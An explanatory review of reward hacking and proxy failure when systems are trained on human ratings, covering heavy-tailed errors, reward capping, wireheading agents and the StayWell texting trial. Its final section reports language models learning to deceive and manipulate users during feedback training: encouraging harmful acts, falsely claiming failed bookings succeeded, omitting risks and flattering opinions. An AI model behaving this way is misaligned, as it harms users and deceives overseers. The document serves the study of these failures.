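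More ratings help only if the errors come from sampling noise, such as the mood of whoever rated each message. Averaging 100 ratings per message instead of one would then cut the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 0.1 and raise the winner's outcome to 2.5. A lasting error comes from the message itself. For example, everyone might enjoy a joke that does nothing for their mood an hour later. Every new rating contains the same error, so the winner's outcome stays at 1.8.

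A designer can distinguish sampling noise from lasting errors by collecting fresh ratings of the winner. These will average about 1.8 if the errors were sampling noise, and 3.5 again if they were lasting. In the second case, only a separate measure of the outcome will show the problem.

### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve, but much more common when they follow a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, while outcomes still follow a bell curve. The table shows the average outcome among messages that reach a minimum proxy score.

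| Minimum proxy score | Mean outcome, bell-curve errors | Mean outcome, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

With heavy-tailed errors, stricter selection eventually removes almost all the benefit. An outcome above 9 is almost impossible, while about one error in 81 is that large. Nearly every message that scores 10 or more therefore has an ordinary outcome and a huge error. The highest-scoring of 100 messages has an average outcome of about 0.3, compared with 1.8 when the errors follow a bell curve.

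*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, may not prevent this. With the errors above, the reference policy writes an answer with an error over 1,000 about once in a million attempts. A new policy could write such an answer once in a hundred attempts and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the mean reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08.

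Larger errors let the policy gain as much reward with even less divergence. The reference policy produces an error over a million once in a trillion attempts. If the new policy does so once in 100,000 attempts, the mean reward again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.00015. Because the policy changes so few of its answers, the penalty is negligible and the average outcome hardly changes.

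With bell-curve errors, raising the mean proxy score by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 25. The best policy at that divergence also improves the outcome by 5. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if outcomes and errors are independent and light-tailed, and outcomes have no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the best policy's outcome without limit.

The heavy-tailed result shows that useless policies with a high reward and a low penalty exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in many cases the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, so real improvement could still occur.

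They also found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models for chatbots. One model's scores roughly followed a bell curve on 30,000 sequences of random text. The other's did so on 16,000 chatbot responses, though its scores on random text were harder to interpret. The researchers then searched for text that the second model would greatly overrate. If 1 percent of answers had used the best text they found, the mean reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and errors in other reward models may behave differently.

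The error in a 1-to-5 rating is limited by the scale, so this problem arises when a reward model turns ratings or comparisons into scores without fixed limits. But the reassuring result for light-tailed errors also assumes that the errors are independent of outcomes. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice, and it can fail with bounded ratings too.

### Qualities that raters can't see

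Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine can judge whether the answer is clear, but may not be able to tell whether it is correct. Their rating can accurately reflect the answer's clarity and still reward the chatbot for a wrong answer.

Suppose people rate answers only on clarity, and an answer's usefulness is its clarity multiplied by its accuracy. The designer examines answers that took 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of effort, split equally between making the answer clear and checking the facts. Their clarity scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their usefulness is 1, 4, 9 and 16. The correlation between clarity and usefulness is 0.98, so clarity looks like an excellent proxy for usefulness.

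A model with a fixed 6 units of effort starts by putting 3 into clarity and 3 into checking. If training moves it to 5 units on clarity and 1 on checking, the rating rises from 3 to 5 while usefulness falls from 9 to 5. With all 6 units on clarity, the rating is 6 and usefulness is 0. Clarity and accuracy rose together in the original answers because some answers took more effort than others, but when total effort is fixed, one can improve only if the other gets worse.

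If a hidden quality such as accuracy is independent of a visible one such as clarity, selecting for clarity leaves accuracy about the same on average. Selecting for clarity lowers accuracy when the two trade off, and training can create a trade-off that the original data didn't contain. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. More ratings from the same kind of people wouldn't correct this. The designer needs raters with more expertise, more time or better tools for checking.

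### Benefits that arrive after the rating

A person may be able to judge a benefit well, but only after it happens. Suppose a sleep programme gets a rating of 2 every morning for the first week and 4 every morning after that, while a relaxing recording always gets a 3. The totals are equal after 14 days, so a ten-day trial favours the recording, 30 to 26, and a four-week trial favours the programme, 98 to 84.

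The designer could ask for ratings later or train on a longer series of them. People may also solve the problem themselves by rating an unpleasant session highly because they expect it to help. Knox and Stone relied on such foresight, so their learner maximised only the immediate reward. A learner that adds up such ratings will count the expected benefits as if they had already happened, and again whenever the session is repeated.

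*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out. Its example has three situations, which we can call waiting, preparation and success. Each step of waiting earns 0, each step of preparation earns −1, and success earns a large reward, say 20. Each time the learner tries to leave waiting, it has a chance of, say, 1 in 100 of reaching preparation. From there it can stay or move on to success, after which it returns to waiting.

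The best policy always tries to move on. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. If people approve of preparation because it leads to success, the reward model might give it +1 instead of −1. A full cycle would then earn 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in preparation forever would earn 1 per step, so the learner would stay there and never succeed. Its true reward would be −1 per step, the worst possible average in this example.

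The preparation reward was wrong by only 2, while the success reward was 20. The error matters so much because the learner can collect the preparation reward at every step but the success reward only rarely. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed amount of confusion between means and ends produces the same failure if success is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

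The usual method of fitting rewards to human comparisons assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. If they also consider what is likely to happen next, the fitted reward will include that future value. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, given enough suitable data, the fitted reward for each situation equals its long-term value plus a constant. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and long-term value.

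Ibarz and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 2018 in an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. People had presumably approved of the climb because it led to the key.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the reward model learns to reward these short exercises, the AI could keep assigning them indefinitely, because curing the patient would end the rewards. The proofs cover only the three-state example. The researchers expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real reward models.

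### Changing the rater, or who is left to rate

A system can also earn a higher rating by changing the person who gives it. Suppose an app sends two messages a day and asks for a rating only after the evening one. An ordinary evening message gets a 4. If the app sends something gloomy in the morning, the same evening message comes as a relief and gets a 4.5. A learner that credits the morning message with the evening rating will learn to send gloomy morning messages, even though they make people's mornings worse.

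Fresh raters can help to detect this, because people who hadn't seen the gloomy message would still give the evening message a 4. If the problem is a hidden quality, though, fresh raters with the same knowledge would make the same mistake.

Looking further ahead can make this problem worse, even though it helps with delayed benefits. A learner that considers only the next rating has no reason to send a gloomy message in the morning, because its reward doesn't come until later. If the designer extends the learner's horizon to capture the benefits of a sleep programme, the learner can also benefit from making people easier to please. (Researchers have observed systems learning to manipulate users, which is part of the record of what happened when designers trained systems on people's ratings.)

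The learner may instead change who gives the ratings. Suppose an app has 60 users who rate their mood 4 and 40 who rate it 2, so the average is 3.2. A new policy slightly annoys everyone. The first group's ratings fall to 3.8 and the second group deletes the app, so the average rises to 3.8 although nobody feels better.

Adding up the rewards instead of averaging them doesn't reliably solve this, because the result depends on where the scale puts zero. The total falls from 55 to 42 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the learner keeps the old policy, but it rises from 10 to 24 on the −1-to-1 scale, so the learner switches to the new one. Correcting for the response rates in old data wouldn't be enough either, because the policy affects who remains, unlike in the earlier example of missing answers. The designer would need to keep measuring the outcome for everyone who started using the app, including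 those who left.

### Defining when a proxy fails

Researchers usually call the exploitation of a flawed reward "reward hacking", but the term is hard to define precisely. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proposed calling a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise it while lowering the true reward.

By this standard, almost every proxy is hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. One policy gives the best answer with probability 0.55 and otherwise the worst, so its mean true reward and mean proxy reward are both 0.55. Another policy always gives the middle answer. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the mean proxy reward to 0.60 but lowers the mean true reward to 0.50, even though the proxy ranks the three answers correctly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports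 that Skalse and colleagues found a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking less strictly, relative to a base policy such as a chatbot before reinforcement learning. They call a proxy "correlated" if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising this proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy.

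Under the definition, optimising a proxy isn't reward hacking if the outcome improves, even by less than the proxy suggests. In the example of the 100 messages with bell-curve errors, the correlation is 0.71 and the winner looks twice as good as it is, but selection still raises the outcome from 0 to 1.8, so this isn't reward hacking. Clarity had a higher correlation with usefulness, 0.98, but optimising it was reward hacking because usefulness fell from 9 to 5. A high correlation under the base policy therefore doesn't guarantee that strongly optimising a proxy will improve the outcome.

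Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management, and in language model training. In each case the proxy and the true reward were correlated at first, but the correlation broke down during optimisation. In the traffic simulation, average vehicle speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drove roughly the way people do.

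Their theory supports keeping the new policy near the base policy, though less restraint is needed when the correlation is stronger. But they recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each probability, divides by the old probability and adds up the results. In the heavy-tailed example, the two extreme policies had KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015. The policies' chi-squared divergences are both about 100, so this penalty wouldn't fade as the errors became larger and rarer, although it could with even heavier tails.

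They compare how often policies reach each situation as well as what the policies do there, because a small change in an early action can lead to very different situations later. Measuring divergence this way gave better true rewards in all of their test environments.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already measured over-optimisation in language models in 2022. Their experiments were synthetic, so they could score answers with a stand-in for the true reward. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, but the stand-in's score eventually fell.

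Fu and colleagues found the same divergence in newer models, using other language models to judge the answers. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, on a dataset of human preferences. Its proxy reward kept rising, but after about 10,000 training steps its answers began to lose more often to those of the original model. The larger Gemma2-9B began the same decline after about 1,500 steps. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually without this decline, so over-optimisation doesn't always appear within a normal training run.

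### Capping the reward with a sigmoid

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, one response is to limit how much a policy can gain from them. Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, PAR takes the reward model's score for the new answer, subtracts its score for a reference answer from the original model, and applies a sigmoid:

PAR reward = sigmoid(score − reference score).

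This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer would be preferred to the reference. Averaging the results over several reference answers is also possible, but one reference worked about as well as ten.

| Score above the reference | PAR reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |

Moving from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while moving from 4 to 10 adds less than 0.02. Subtracting the reference score starts training at the steepest part of the curve, where improvements raise the reward most. If the original scores were already around 4 and the designer didn't subtract the reference score, the policy would start on the flat part and learn slowly.

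Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each trained model's answers against those of the same model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won on a public benchmark, adjusted for answer length, so 50 percent means no improvement.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
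| Unchanged reward model scores | 0.10% |
| Standardising with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.00% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.67% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| PAR | 70.81% |

Training with the unchanged scores ruined the model. When a user asked for help with a presentation, it answered with a nearly meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. The same starting model, trained with unchanged scores on a second dataset, discussed Caribbean holidays at length without giving the price comparison the user had asked for.

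Clipping also limits the reward, but it did no better than leaving the scores unchanged. The model's answers more than tripled in length. The clipping limits depend on the mean and standard deviation of the scores, so they may have risen along with the policy's scores. PAR compares each answer with answers from a fixed original model, so rising scores don't move its limits. The failure of clipping shows that the position of the limits and the shape of the reward curve matter, not just whether the reward is limited.

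During a second pass through the data, win rates fell for the averaged reward models and the minimum–maximum method, while PAR's remained fairly stable. Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's preferences roughly matched the judge's win rates up to a preference of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.39 above the reference, and became less reliable after that. PAR limits the total reward gain above this point to 0.2.

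With unmodified scores, two of the four models that Fu and colleagues trained with PPO on the second dataset collapsed, and a third declined gradually. PAR prevented all three failures. Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons from one of these PAR runs. They preferred the trained model's answers 70.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5 percent, and agreed with that judge on about three-quarters of the individual comparisons.

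Some of PAR's benefit comes from more stable training rather than a more accurate proxy. PPO uses a second network, called a critic, to predict returns, which is harder when rewards are large. In several runs that used the scores unchanged, even the proxy reward, which training was meant to increase, eventually collapsed. Bounding the reward helps to prevent this.

PAR had less effect with GRPO, which has no critic. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on unmodified reward scores, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent. It also fell with PAR, ending at about 62 percent. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 74 percent.

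Group standardisation may also have weakened the cap. Suppose four answers score 3, 4, 5 and 6 above the reference. Their PAR rewards are nearly equal, at 0.953, 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives advantages of −1.64, 0.04, 0.68 and 0.92. The learner therefore makes full-sized updates again, even though all four scores are in the unreliable range.

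Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model found during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before it gets worse.

### What a cap can't repair

A cap limits the gain from extreme scores. In the heavy-tailed example, always choosing the message with the highest score gives an average outcome of about 0.3. Treating all scores above 3 as equal and choosing among those messages at random raises the average to 0.84. With bell-curve errors, high scores contain useful information and a cap discards some of it, so a cap at 2 reduces the average outcome of the selected message from 1.8 to 1.3.

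The designer also has to cap each answer's reward before averaging because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, applying a sigmoid to the mean reward doesn't prevent the failure under a KL penalty. In the example where one answer in 100,000 has an error over a million, the mean reward rises by at least 10. The sigmoid of that mean is at least 0.99995, close to the maximum of 1, and the KL penalty is close to 0. If the designer applies the sigmoid to each answer's reward first, the rare answer can add at most 0.00001 to the mean.

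Neither version corrects a wrong ranking below the cap. If a flattering answer scores 2 above the reference and an honest one scores 1 above it, PAR gives them rewards of 0.88 and 0.73. Training therefore still favours the flattering answer, though by a smaller margin. A rating from 1 to 5 is already bounded, and the bound didn't help in the examples with the hidden inaccuracies, the gloomy mornings or the departing users.

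Like any nonlinear transformation, a sigmoid can also change which policy has the highest average reward. This changes the objective, though a designer who distrusts very high scores might welcome that.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that bounded rewards can also fail when an agent is extremely capable. If the agent can find the highest-ranked reachable outcome, it will choose it whether the reward is 1 or 1,000. They prove that, under certain conditions, this choice is safe only if the reward function contains an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences. The main proof makes the unrealistic assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but they extend it to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value. They also prove that even a little information about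 the designer's preferences can be useful if the designer limits how strongly the agent optimises.

### A bounded signal that agents can fill themselves

A cap limits how much an agent can gain by interfering with its own reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this removes the incentive to tamper, using simulated agents in small grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

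As well as a reward for finishing, each agent had three simulated needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the matching activity reduced it. The agent's "drive" was the sum of the squared needs, and its extra reward at each step was

drive before the step − drive after the step.

Over an episode, these differences add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the drive can't fall below 0, so the agent's total reward can't exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to 0. This is a form of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal instead of doing the task.

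The reset action made training fail far more often. In the main task, 2 of 80 training runs succeeded with the action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The 80 runs covered four settings, with 20 random starting points (seeds) in each. In a second task, none of the 20 runs with the action succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

The reward function doesn't favour this behaviour. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46, at the settings used for these runs, by resetting its needs once or twice and finishing the task. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. They hadn't become skilled at tampering either, since their choices remained close to random and in two of the main task's four settings they pressed the reset less often than they would have by chance.

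Metoyer suggests that even an agent acting at random presses the reset often enough to keep the needs low and collect almost all of the bounded reward. Frequent small rewards from resetting may then outweigh the rare reward for finishing, particularly when the learner standardises advantages within each batch. He didn't test this explanation. Agents given the extra reward still failed with standardisation turned off, but agents without the extra reward failed too, so the comparison can't confirm the explanation or rule it out.

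In one setting with standardisation, agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the bounded signal raised this to 20 of 20, but only 1 of 20 runs succeeded when the agents also had the reset action, which let them fill the signal directly.

Penalising each reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded with a penalty of 0.01, but all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1, although learning was slower than with no reset action. An app could face a similar problem if asking people for a 5 were easier than helping them, but the designer would have to detect such requests to penalise them.

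The experiment involved no human ratings or language models. It used two simple tasks and a single learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings, and most agents could press the reset at any time without penalty. Metoyer recorded his predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses weren't supported. For example, he had expected agents to keep pressing the reset despite a penalty of 0.1. He compared finishing with tampering only after the experiments, and the comparison covers only the layouts he sampled.

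## What happened when systems were trained on people's ratings?

To find out whether a rating works as a reward, researchers have to train a system on it and measure the intended outcome separately. In the StayWell trial, the algorithm learned from daily mood ratings, while depression and anxiety were measured with questionnaires.

### The StayWell trial

StayWell is a 60-day programme of supportive text messages based on cognitive behavioural therapy and the related dialectical behaviour therapy. Figueroa and colleagues (2021) planned to compare messages chosen by an algorithm with messages chosen at random. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that added a control arm with no supportive messages.

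In the adaptive arm, the algorithm chose each day between six kinds of tip and no tip, and among three time windows for sending it. One kind of tip encouraged people to build routines, and another taught ways to tolerate distress. In the random arm, each option was equally likely. Three hours after the tip, people received a text request to rate their mood from 1 to 9. The control arm received the same mood questions, reminders and feedback as the other arms, but no tips.

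The algorithm fitted a separate linear regression for each person and updated it every morning. It predicted mood from the day of the week, the person's average rating over the past week, and which tips they had received and when. It then tried to send the tip that would produce the highest rating. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues do not mention converting the ratings to a bounded reward. A linear conversion would not have changed which tip had the highest predicted rating, unless the regression included a prior or penalty with a fixed scale.

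The final sample was 1,121 adults in the United States, 78 percent of them women. It left out 54 people who had texted "Stop" and 97 people in the adaptive arm who had not received the algorithm's messages as intended because of a coding error. Leaving people out after randomisation can make the arms less comparable. Of the 1,121, 949 completed the questionnaires at the end. Depression scores on the PHQ-8 questionnaire run from 0 to 24 and anxiety scores on the GAD-7 from 0 to 21, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

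| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with final scores | 313 | 322 | 314 |
| Depression at the start | 11.52 | 10.89 | 10.91 |
| Depression at the end | 8.38 | 8.39 | 8.25 |
| Fall in depression (95% interval) | 3.14 (2.61 to 3.66) | 2.50 (1.96 to 3.04) | 2.66 (2.10 to 3.22) |
| Anxiety at the start | 10.56 | 9.81 | 9.95 |
| Anxiety at the end | 7.62 | 7.71 | 7.77 |
| Fall in anxiety (95% interval) | 2.94 (2.42 to 3.45) | 2.10 (1.57 to 2.64) | 2.18 (1.66 to 2.71) |

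Across all arms, depression fell by 25 percent and anxiety by 24 percent. The differences between arms were not statistically significant for depression (p = 0.234) or anxiety (p = 0.053).

The adaptive arm improved most on both measures, but it also started with the worst scores. Its depression score started 0.63 points higher than the random arm's and fell 0.64 points further, so the two arms finished almost level. People with worse scores have more room to improve, and an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a more typical one. The larger fall is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm helped.

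The StayWell trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adaptive arm's advantage over the random arm, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about −0.1 to 1.4 points on the depression scale. If the true advantage were 0.64 points, a trial would need roughly 900 people per arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, almost three times as many as StayWell had.

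People in the adaptive arm answered the fewest mood questions, 74 percent, compared with 76 percent in the random arm and 81 percent in the control arm. The researchers had expected the adaptive arm to answer the most. The control arm's response rate was statistically significantly higher than that of both the adaptive arm (p = 0.006) and the random arm (p = 0.043). People who received feedback on their ratings a third of the time answered slightly more questions (80 percent) than those who always received it (76 percent).

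After seeing these results, the researchers split people by how severe their symptoms had been at the start. Among the 403 people with depression scores below 10, the adaptive arm improved by 1.18 points more than the random arm (p = 0.028). The arms did not differ significantly among people with higher depression scores (p = 0.664), or in either anxiety group (p = 0.122 for milder symptoms and 0.566 for more severe ones). Even if the algorithm had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 19 percent of the time, so the finding for milder depression needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

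### Why the algorithm may not have helped

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues compare depression, anxiety and response rates between the arms, but not mood ratings, so we can't tell whether the algorithm raised mood ratings, which were its reward. If mood had improved more in the adaptive arm but depression had not, mood would look like a poor proxy. If the algorithm didn't improve mood, the trial provides little evidence about whether mood is a good proxy.

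The algorithm seems to have hardly personalised the kind of tip, judging by the messages people received. On average, people got each option 8.1 to 8.5 times in the random arm and 8.0 to 8.4 times in the adaptive arm, and the most anyone got a single option was 18 times in both arms. If the algorithm had found someone's best kind of tip, it should have sent that kind much more often. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues report that the choice of tips varied more in the adaptive arm, but there is little sign of it in these figures. The algorithm may still have learned something about timing, or about which tip suited which day.

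The algorithm may have had little to learn. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the mood ratings of 373 people in the random arm, where tips were assigned at random. Compared with sending nothing, the six kinds of tip raised mood by between 0.007 and 0.053 points on a 1-to-9 scale. None of these effects was statistically significant, and the 95 percent confidence intervals extend no higher than about 0.16 points. Even an algorithm that always sent the kind of tip that worked best on average would have improved mood very little.

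Two earlier StayWell trials, with 303 and 266 people, had similar results. *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* (Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant difference between kinds of tip in either trial. Only the second trial also compared tips with no tip, and that difference was not significant either.

A small average effect can hide larger effects that differ between people or situations. In the 2026 analysis, tips about building mastery and about relationships raised mood when people in fair or poor health received them in the morning. These tips worked less well for people in better health. Tips about pleasant activities and about looking after one's body worked less well in the late afternoon, perhaps because people had less of the day left to follow them. The analysis compared six kinds of tip across several characteristics, so some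 of these patterns could be due to chance.

Mood ratings were also 0.086 points higher when the message window was between 3 and 6 pm. Figueroa and colleagues describe afternoon messages as more effective in their abstract, but in their results section they treat this as a difference in mood by time of day. People may feel better later in the day whether or not they get a tip.

The StayWell algorithm was meant to find differences between individuals, but it had very few ratings from each person. Someone who answered 74 percent of the questions over 58 days gave about 43 ratings, or roughly six for each of the seven options. If a person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of six ratings has a standard error of 0.58. One kind of tip would have to be rated about 1.2 points higher than another for the difference to be twice its standard error. Arévalo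 Avalos and colleagues suggest that a model trained on everyone's ratings might have done better. It would have had tens of thousands of ratings, but it would have found fewer of the differences between individuals.

The missing answers could also have biased the comparison between tips if people skipped the question when they felt low. The researchers say that missing ratings may have harmed the algorithm's performance, but they don't describe how the algorithm handled days without a rating.

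Mood three hours after a tip may also be a poor proxy for depression two months later, because some benefits may take weeks to appear. In the earlier trials, average mood rose for the first two to three weeks and then stayed level, whatever kind of tip people received. This rise is consistent with the overall fall in depression, but it doesn't show that tips which raise mood also reduce depression.

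The control arm improved, and Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that answering a daily question about mood may itself be an effective treatment, since therapists often ask patients to monitor their moods. If so, everyone in the trial received that treatment. But people often join a mental health trial when they feel worse than usual, and many would have improved anyway. Those who started with depression scores of 10 or more improved by 4.45 points on average, and those below 10 by only 0.47, as we would expect if some of the improvement was a return to normal. Measuring how much the monitoring helped would require a group that received no texts.

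### Rewarding behaviour instead of a rating

Some health researchers have decided against using self-reports as the reward. LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The app can send a reminder when someone arrives at a restaurant or grocery shop, and in one group a contextual bandit decides whether to send it. The designers considered asking people about their food choices at the time. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons they rejected this: answering would be too much of a burden, many answers might be missing, and people's reports might not match what they did.

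The reward is instead 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving and 0 if they don't. The phone records this automatically, so no data are missing because people didn't reply. A longer window would count more people who used the app because of the reminder, but also more who opened it for other reasons.

Opening the app is only a proxy for choosing food with less salt, and Gonzalez and colleagues expect it to become a worse one as the trial goes on. Suppose a reminder at first raises the chance that someone opens the app from 10 to 40 percent. By the last month, the same person knows which foods to buy and opens the app 5 percent of the time with or without a reminder. The reminder now adds nothing to the reward, even if it still helps the person keep choosing those foods, so the algorithm may send too few reminders. The researchers accepted this risk partly because people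 tire of notifications.

The trial's main outcome is salt intake, which is separate from the reward. Gonzalez and colleagues described the design before the trial finished and planned to check afterwards whether opening the app had been a suitable proxy.

The reward in MiWaves, an app intended to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, combines behaviour with self-report. In spring 2024, 122 people each took part for 30 days, and the app's algorithm decided twice a day whether to message each of them. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward as follows.

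| What the person did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Did not open the app or complete the check-in | 0 |
| Browsed the app for more than 10 seconds but did not complete the check-in | 1 |
| Completed the check-in and said they had not thought about or used the app's ideas | 2 |
| Completed the check-in and said they had | 3 |

The reward is meant to measure engagement, so it makes sense to score silence lowest, as it would not in a mood survey. The even spacing between scores still matters. If one message always leads to a check-in but never to using an idea, its mean reward is 2. If another leads to both half the time and to nothing otherwise, its mean reward is 1.5. The algorithm would prefer the first message, although only the second gets anyone to use the app's advice. A message earns at most 1 when someone uses an idea but skips the check-in.

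The check-ins also asked about cannabis use. The algorithm used the latest answer to describe the person's situation, but left it out of the reward. Ghosh and colleagues assume that people who engage more will use less cannabis. They describe how the algorithm works but don't report whether cannabis use fell, so they don't test that assumption.

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, could base its reward on sensor measurements of brushing instead of self-reports or app use, but no sensor can measure mood directly.

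### Language models trained on simulated users

The StayWell algorithm could only choose from messages that the researchers had written, so it had few ways to win good ratings dishonestly. A language model writes its own messages, so it has far more. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave when trained on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

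The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as such a user might. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO, a method that learns from single good-or-bad labels, then repeated the process with the updated model. They created four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating than an honest one.

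| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes being encouraged | Encourage them |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings after trying it | Leave out the risks |
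| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All of these models are older and much less capable than those in use in 2026. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often current systems would learn it.

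In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is plausible for the booking tool, since nobody can see the error, but most people in a therapy conversation probably wouldn't reward bad advice. So the researchers made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

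A calculation shows why such a small group can affect training. Suppose 90 percent of ordinary users approve of good advice and 10 percent approve of harmful advice, while among vulnerable users the figures are 30 percent and 90 percent. The approval rates for three policies are as follows.

| Policy | Approval among all users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 88.8% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
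| Harmful advice for vulnerable users only | 90.0% |

The third policy has the highest reward if the model can distinguish the two groups. It raises overall approval by only 1.2 percentage points, so a designer who looked at the average would see a slight improvement. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

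One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing examples from standard safety datasets into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the added examples, training on vulnerable users often left the benchmark scores unchanged. When only 2 percent of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

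The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a strict cut-off on a 1-to-5 harm score and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by questioning their travel plans, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that remained taught the model to be harmful.

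The researchers also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

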